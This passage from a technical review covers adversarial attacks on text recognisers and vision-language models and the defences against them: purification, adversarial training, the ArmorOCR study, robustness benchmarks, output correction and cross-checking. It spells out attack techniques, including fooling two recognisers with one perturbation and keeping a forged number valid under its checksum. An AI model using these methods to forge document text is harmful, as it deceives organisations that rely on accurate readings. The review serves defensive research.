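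The table does not fit this explanation perfectly. Almost every attack succeeded on both TRBA and Rosetta, yet TRBA had 46.7% of letters correct and Rosetta 69.7%. If both had output the same target words, these figures would match. Either the targets differed between recognisers, or an attack could count as a success without producing the exact target.

The improvement on CRNN suggests that success was defined more loosely than as an exact match with the target. If 78.8% of the outputs still matched the target exactly, those words could not have gained any correct letters. Even if every other word had gone from entirely wrong to entirely right, average accuracy per word would have risen by only 21.2 points, but the reported rise is 22.9. For RARE, the reported rise is 13.9 points, but the maximum should be about 12. Averaging over letters instead of words could explain both discrepancies,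 but only if the words that improved were longer than average.

The figures fit better if any wrong output counted as a successful attack. The share of entirely correct words would then be 21.2% for CRNN, which matches the $p^n$ formula for words of 4.5 letters. For the other recognisers, the matching length is between 3.8 and 4.9 letters, which is plausible for ordinary English. This evidence is circumstantial, and the interpretation contradicts the paper's description of success as output of the target text. If the interpretation is right, the defence may prevent forgeries more often than the table suggests, because some of the remaining errors would be accidental misreadings, not the attacker's chosen word.

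### Missing comparisons

Even without purification, cutting, padding and rejoining a word can shift its letters slightly and alter the gaps between them. This matters because FAWA's perturbation depends on both the target letter and its neighbours. Measuring the autoencoder's benefit would require cutting and rejoining the same words without purifying them. Kumar and colleagues do not report this comparison, or one with binarisation or blur. In Chen and Xu's test, blur roughly halved the success of a targeted attack. The recogniser and attack were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result is a reason to compare an elaborate purifier with a simple baseline.

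The paper also does not report recognition accuracy for clean words after cutting and purification. If the process changed one clean letter in 50 into another, about 11% of six-letter words would contain an error. An organisation that receives few adversarial documents could lose more from those errors than it gains from the defence.

The tests on words include no adaptive attack. An adaptive version of FAWA would have to compute its watermark through the cutting, the autoencoder and the recogniser, or use BPDA to treat the cutting and the autoencoder as if they left the image unchanged. The results on single characters suggest that adapting the attack in this way could restore much of its success. The study also did not test transformer recognisers or page readers.

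### Where to cut

Kumar and colleagues do not say how they found the boundaries between letters. They generated the word images with software, which has to place each letter and so could have supplied the boundaries. A scanned document has no record of where each letter was placed, so a system reading one would have to find the boundaries itself.

The simplest way to split a word into characters is to cut at columns without ink. A watermark across the word fills those gaps, so it would have to be removed first, for example by binarisation. But if binarisation removes the watermark well enough to find the letters, the recogniser might be able to read the binarised image directly.

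Letters that touch have no blank column between them. An "r" next to an "n" can look like an "m", and some typefaces join "f" and "i" into one shape. In cursive handwriting and Arabic script, most letters connect. Software often can't tell where one letter ends without first recognising the letters, which is one reason word-level recognisers replaced systems that cut words apart. A purifier trained on whole letters may also make a bad cut worse, for instance by rebuilding half of an "m" as a clean "n".

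Purifying each character separately also discards useful context, because the autoencoder processes a damaged letter without its neighbours. Centring can remove information too, since a comma and an apostrophe may look identical once each is centred in its own image. This problem does not arise in the Kumar dataset, which contains only letters.

As with older character-wise systems, attackers might be able to reuse a perturbed letter in other words. They could also attack the step that cuts words into letters. A few dark pixels between two letters could make the software treat them as one, and a small break in an "m" could make it cut the letter in two. Either change would give the purifier a shape unlike any letter in its training data, so the attack would not have to fool the recogniser directly.

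## Training recognisers to resist and checking what they output

Purification leaves the recogniser unchanged. A defender who controls the recogniser can also train it on attacked images, and anyone who uses its output can check the text for signs of an attack.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on a fixed set of images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a limit $\varepsilon$:

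$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,t)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is training. For each batch of images, the program runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights using the attacked images and their correct text. It must repeat the attack for every batch because a perturbation that caused errors with the old weights may not cause them with the new ones. With ten PGD steps, each update takes 11 gradient computations instead of one.

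The number of possible outputs matters because PGD finds only a local maximum of the loss. If it always found the true maximum, a value below log 2 (about 0.69) would show that the correct string keeps a probability above 0.5 under every allowed perturbation, so no other string could be more likely. In practice, PGD tends to reach the easiest errors. In a CTC recogniser those are often deleted letters, so training could teach the recogniser to keep its letters and still leave it open to reading "hire" as "fire". A defender can run a separate targeted attack towards each of a digit classifier's nine wrong labels, but a word has too many close neighbours for this to be practical.

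Lookalike words cause a different problem, as in the earlier example of a "c" and an "e" that differ by six pixels. If the L2 limit in training is more than half the distance between them, an image halfway between the two lies within the limit of both, and no recogniser can read it as both, whatever its weights.

An L-infinity limit avoids the contradiction on clean print. Each of the six pixels differs by the full range from white to black, so the limit would have to reach 0.5 before an altered "c" could match an altered "e". A limit that suits clean print can still be too large for a faint scan. If the gap in the "c" is only 0.1 lighter than the bar of the "e", a limit of 13/255 already allows the two to match.

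### Few tests on words

*Accurate and Robust Scene Text Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) seems to be the only study devoted to adversarial training of word-level recognisers. It generates adversarial examples during training and reports that both robustness and ordinary accuracy improved across seven public datasets, with the largest accuracy gains on low-resolution images. The gain in ordinary accuracy would be welcome, since adversarial training often makes image classifiers less accurate on clean images. But the abstract does not name the attacks or give accuracy figures for clean or attacked images, so it is weak evidence of how much protection the training provides.

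The small recognisers in *STR-Cert* were also trained on adversarial images, but the figures given earlier for them are shares of images certified, not accuracies under attack. For TrOCR, *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* only suggests adversarial training as a defence.

Other work trains the components around the recogniser. *BusiNet* (2022) applies adversarial training to text detection in business documents to cope with ordinary noise. *Adversarial Training with OCR modality Perturbation for Scene-Text Visual Question Answering* (2024) trains a question-answering model to tolerate OCR errors, but does not prevent the misreading.

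Adversarial training can fail against attacks it did not include, as a test on single characters shows. With CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to keep out bots, the website is the attacker and the bot's owner defends the recogniser. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Text CAPTCHAs Using Adversarial Examples*, tested their CAPTCHAs on classifiers that had undergone adversarial training. One, a ResNet50 network, reached 96.18% accuracy in training but read only 3.96% of the new attack images. Random guessing among the 55 possible characters would give 1.8%.

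This test was harsher than most attacks on documents. Before adding a perturbation, the method mixes each character with a misleading one, keeping each pixel of the true character with probability 0.9 and each pixel of the false one with probability 0.4. The result shows that training against one kind of attack can fail to protect against another, but it is not evidence of how a word-level recogniser would cope with faint noise.

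### ArmorOCR: learning from easier views

*ArmorOCR*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Ant Group and two Chinese universities, is the most detailed recent attempt to train a model to read hostile text, but it addresses a different problem. It deals with text that people can read but vision-language models often can't, such as words hidden in an AI-generated landscape or letters made of dots. Shrinking, stretching or flipping such an image often makes the text easier for a model to read. Earlier methods applied these changes every time they read an image, but ArmorOCR uses them only in training, so the finished model needs only the original image.

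The first stage trains a student with the help of a teacher. Both start as the same model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The student receives the original image, while the teacher receives the transformed version that a larger model found easiest to read. The teacher also receives the correct text and a description of how the image was made. The student writes an analysis and an answer, and at each token the training compares the student's probabilities, $p_s$, with those the teacher gives for the same position, $p_t$. For tokens in the answer, the loss is

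$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s)=\sum_k p_t(k)\log\frac{p_t(k)}{p_s(k)}$$

which is zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives "V" a probability of 0.9 and "Y" 0.1, and the student has them the other way round, the loss is 1.76.

The analysis may contain uncertain reasoning, so the method gives each of its tokens a weight that depends on how confident the teacher is compared with the student:

$$g=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Big(\gamma\big[\log\max_k p_t(k)-\log\max_k p_s(k)\big]\Big)$$

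With $\gamma=1$, the weight is 0.75 if the teacher's top probability is 0.9 and the student's is 0.3, and 0.25 if these are reversed.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. There are four tasks, each with its own reward:

- When the model has to locate a given text, the reward is the overlap between its box and the correct one.
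- When it has to read a given box, the reward is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string.
- When it has to find and read all the text, the reward is an F1 score. A pair of box and text counts as correct if the overlap is at least 0.5 and the text is at least 90% similar.
- When it has to answer a question about the text, the reward is 1 if the response contains the right answer and 0 otherwise.

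The 90% rule is too lenient for some documents. A ten-digit account number with one wrong digit still counts as correct in the third task, even though a forger might want that change.

### What AdvSpot measures

The same paper introduces AdvSpot, a benchmark of 383 images, sorted into five categories and 13 types, with 389 questions about text in particular places. An answer counts as correct if it contains the right text, even among other words. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen3-VL-8B before and after the training.

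| Category | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging degradation | Blur, glare and other capture faults | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| | Compression and other later damage | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Spatial manipulation | Rotated text | 48.6 | 54.3 |
| | Mirrored text | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| | Tiny text | 60.0 | 57.1 |
| Glyph variations | Stylised letters | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| | Unusual handwriting | 36.7 | 46.7 |
| Visual encoding | Letters made of symbols | 0.0 | 68.6 |
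| | Letters made of dots | 23.3 | 63.3 |
| | Letters made of lines | 2.9 | 54.3 |
| Contextual blending | Text merged into an AI-generated scene | 5.7 | 82.9 |
| | Low contrast | 45.7 | 42.9 |
| | Patterns laid over text | 26.7 | 66.7 |

Overall accuracy rose from 29.8% to 46.8% after the first stage and to 57.1% after the second. The best model without this training, Gemini-3.6-Flash, scored 47.6%, and GPT-5.6-sol scored 22.9%. The transformed views account for much of the first stage's gain, since accuracy reached only 34.7% when the teacher was given the original image instead. On three ordinary OCR benchmarks, the model did about as well after training as before.

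The gains are very uneven. Almost nine tenths of the additional correct answers come from five types: the three kinds of visual encoding, the AI-generated scenes and the overlaid patterns. The training generator produced images of the same five types. The three small falls are one question each, since each type has only 30 or 35 examples. In a separate test with new generation settings for four of the five types, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 59.3%, so the model did not just memorise the generator's settings. But the test covered only types of design the model had trained on.

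Results on another collection of hidden text, SmuggleBench, were much weaker. The average score rose from 13.3 to 17.1, below the 18.4 that Gemini-3-Flash reached without special training. For text hidden in AI-generated illusions, the score was 8.2, compared with 82.9% for the similar type on AdvSpot. The two benchmarks are scored differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the skill does not transfer well to images made by other people.

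### Hard-to-read designs and optimised perturbations

AdvSpot's images are adversarial only in the sense that models find their text harder to read than people do. The researchers collected real images that might contain such text, rather than computing images against a model's weights, and kept those in which two annotators agreed on the wording.

The training has no inner maximisation either. Filtering removed synthetic images that Qwen3-VL-8B could already read, leaving harder ones, but this happened only once, before training began. Adversarial training searches for new weaknesses after every update. The paper reports no gradient attack on the finished model, so there is no evidence that it resists PGD better than the original.

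Mirrored text and PGD perturbations also expose different weaknesses. In a test on 100 pairs of images with the same text, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 99% to 2% when the text was mirrored, although it located the text almost as well as before. The model seems unable to read mirrored letters, but it can learn to with practice. A PGD perturbation leaves the letters upright and in an ordinary font, and exploits the output's sensitivity to small pixel changes. There is no particular reason to expect reading practice to change that sensitivity.

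### Ordinary damage is not an attacker

Blur and bad weather are easier to defend against than an attacker because they don't depend on the model. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, measured how such damage affects 18 systems. Their benchmark, OCR-Robust, has 812 questions about images that contain text. It applies five kinds of damage (glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow) at three strengths each, for 15 conditions.

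With $A$ for accuracy on clean images and $A_i$ for accuracy under condition $i$, two of the measures are

$$\text{average retention}=\frac1{15}\sum_{i=1}^{15}\min\Big(\frac{A_i}{A},1\Big),\qquad \text{worst-case retention}=\frac{\min_i A_i}{A}$$

The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under the worst condition, which is calculated from the worst-case retention. The first two columns mostly cover documents, receipts, handwriting and photographed text, and the last two cover charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

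| System | Text: clean | Text: worst | Charts and tables: clean | Charts and tables: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.7 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 59.7 | 71.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.7 | 69.7 | 78.2 | 48.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 62.9 | 49.9 | 61.5 | 40.0 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, then GPT-5.1 | 52.9 | 39.8 | 26.4 | 21.2 |

The best system on clean charts and tables, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, fell behind both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 under the worst condition. High retention can also be misleading. The system that extracts text first and then reasons about it kept 98.2% of its accuracy on charts and tables on average, but its accuracy was low to begin with. Cheng and colleagues score answers to questions, many of which require reasoning, so the figures do not measure how accurately each system transcribed the text.

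Even the worst case here is much milder than an attack, because every image receives the same kind of damage at the same strength. Suppose a benchmark has two images, and a model misreads the first only under blur and the second only under snow. Its accuracy is 50% in both conditions, so the worst-case retention is 0.5. An attacker who can choose the damage for each image would blur the first and add snow to the second, reducing accuracy to zero.

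A real attacker also chooses among far more than 15 changes. In Han and colleagues' tests, random changes inside a watermark did little harm to Qwen2.5-VL, while optimised changes of similar size made it fail on almost every question. A model that resisted every perturbation within some limit would also resist random noise within that limit, which is the reasoning behind *BusiNet*'s training. But resisting random noise does not guarantee resistance to optimised changes, so a high score on OCR-Robust is a reason to trust a system with poor scans, but not with documents from someone who wants to deceive it.

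### Correcting the output

A defender can also leave the recogniser alone and repair the text. A common way to do this chooses the word $w$ that best explains the output $o$:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_w\ P(w)\,P(o\mid w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is how likely the word $w$ is, either in general or in its sentence, and $P(o\mid w)$ is how often the recogniser turns $w$ into $o$. This method easily corrects an output such as "hospitol".

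"Fire" in place of "hire" is a much harder case. Suppose the two words are equally common, and the recogniser reads "h" and "f" correctly 98% of the time but misreads "h" as "f" once in 1,000 times. The output "fire" is then 980 times as likely to come from a printed "fire" as from a printed "hire". The rest of the sentence would change the result only if it favoured "hire" by more than 980 to 1, which it does not in "The board voted to hire the director".

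The misreading rate in this calculation comes from ordinary errors, but an attacker can make the recogniser turn "h" into "f" almost every time. A corrector that allowed for this would assign both words about the same probability and have no basis for choosing between them.

Social networks extract text from images to find spam and abuse, and some people alter the pixels or spelling of the text to evade the filter. Most errors in this setting are repairable, and Imam, Vasilakis and Kolovos (2022) developed an algorithm to correct them in *OCR post-correction for detecting adversarial text images*. The algorithm improved the robustness of three OCR models by at least 10% and corrected adversarial text better than five spelling checkers. In a separate test, 91% of participants could read the altered images.

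A 10% gain in accuracy can still leave many errors. If an attack reduces accuracy to 50%, the gain raises it to 60% if measured in percentage points, or 55% if relative. Partial repairs can help an abuse filter, which needs only enough words to recognise the message, but a payment system needs every digit to be correct.

Some recognisers make such corrections internally. ABINet, described in MMOCR's *Text Recognition Models*, passes its first reading through a language model and refines it over several rounds. It does well on low-quality images, but an attacker who has its weights can include the language model in the attack.

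Spelling correction can even help the attacker, who then doesn't need to make the recogniser output the exact target word. If a perturbation makes the recogniser read "hire" as "fjre", a spelling checker that picks the nearest word returns "fire", which is one edit away, while "hire" is two.

### Why gibberish is easier to catch than a forgery

A check can also flag suspicious text for a person to compare with the image. This works well for the crude failures that Sun and colleagues saw in DeepSeek-OCR: repetition, output that stops too early, and fragments of the model's instructions. Software can search for repeated passages and known instructions, and compare the amount of text with the number of printed lines.

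Word recognisers make both obvious and plausible errors. In examples from Xu and colleagues, untargeted attacks turned "you" into "youu" and "2003" into "2oo", while targeted attacks turned "food" into "fool" and "2000" into "2020". The next table adds some invented cases.

| Printed | Output | Dictionary or format rule | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| you | youu | flags it | flags it |
| 2003 | 2oo | flags it if a year must have four digits | probably flags it |
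| We ordered food | We ordered fool | accepts it | flags it |
| We will hire her | We will fire her | accepts it | accepts it |
| The total is $401 | The total is $701 | accepts it | accepts it |
| Tuesday, May 19 | Tuesday, May 12 | accepts it, and so does a calendar | accepts it |

A dictionary catches only strings that are not words, so it would also have missed the attacks by Yuan and colleagues, whose targets were common words. A language model catches words that don't fit the sentence, but not a lookalike antonym or a different amount if the new sentence is as plausible as the old one. In the last row, moving the date by exactly a week keeps the weekday correct and changes only one digit.

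Making the language model stricter produces false alarms. If it flags one correct word in 500, a 500-word page has one false alarm on average, and names and technical terms will cause more. Someone then has to check nearly every page, which removes much of the benefit of OCR. An attack that leaves no recognisable words, such as one that changes every letter, is hard to repair but easy to detect.

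### Comparing different readers

A second recogniser can catch a forgery even when the forged text makes sense, because it only has to read the image differently. When Chen and Xu gave Tesseract the images they had computed for another recogniser, it output the target sentence for 19.6% of them. A system that compared the two readings would therefore have accepted the forged sentence on at most that share of the images.

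Comparing the output of two recognisers works best on a few important fields. Suppose each recogniser misreads 1% of words, independently of the other. For a single amount, at least one of them is wrong about 2% of the time, so false alarms are rare. On a page of 300 words, the chance that both read everything correctly is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so a person would have to check almost every page.

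An attacker who knows about the second reader can attack both at once by adding their losses:

$$\min_\delta\ L_1(x+\delta,t')+L_2(x+\delta,t')+\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2$$

If the outputs of two recognisers are compared, an attacker needs one perturbation that works on both, and it probably has to be larger. If the attacker can't see the second model's weights, the perturbation has to transfer from the first model, and perturbations aimed at an exact output rarely do. The recognisers should differ in design and training data, since two versions of the same model may share weaknesses. Matching outputs can still be wrong, as the attack on cheques sometimes made both recognisers output the same wrong amount.

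### Checksums and second sources

Some numbers have a built-in check, such as the Luhn rule for payment card numbers. Starting from the right, the rule doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. The number 79927398713 gives 70 and passes. If an attack turns the last 7 into a 1, the total is 64 and the number fails. Any change to a single digit makes a valid number fail.

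The checksum rule is public, so an attacker can allow for it. Changing the final 3 to a 9 as well gives 79927398119, which adds up to 70 again. The attacker now has to change two digits instead of one. If each change succeeded independently 80% of the time, the success rate would fall from 80% to 64%. Checking the arithmetic on an invoice has the same effect. If the items cost $90 and $50 and the total is $140, an attacker who changes the total to $740 must also change one of the items, for example from $90 to $690.

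A check against a source outside the image is much harder to defeat. A company can compare the invoice total with its own purchase order, or the account number with the one it paid last time. Changing the pixels doesn't change those records, however many recognisers the attack fools. The source has to be one the attacker doesn't control. A text layer in the same PDF is a poor choice, because whoever altered the page image could have rewritten the text layer too.

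Many documents have no such record. A letter containing the word "hire" may be the only evidence of its author's decision, and a new supplier has no payment history. The remaining check is for a person to read the important words in the image, where the perturbation has left them legible.
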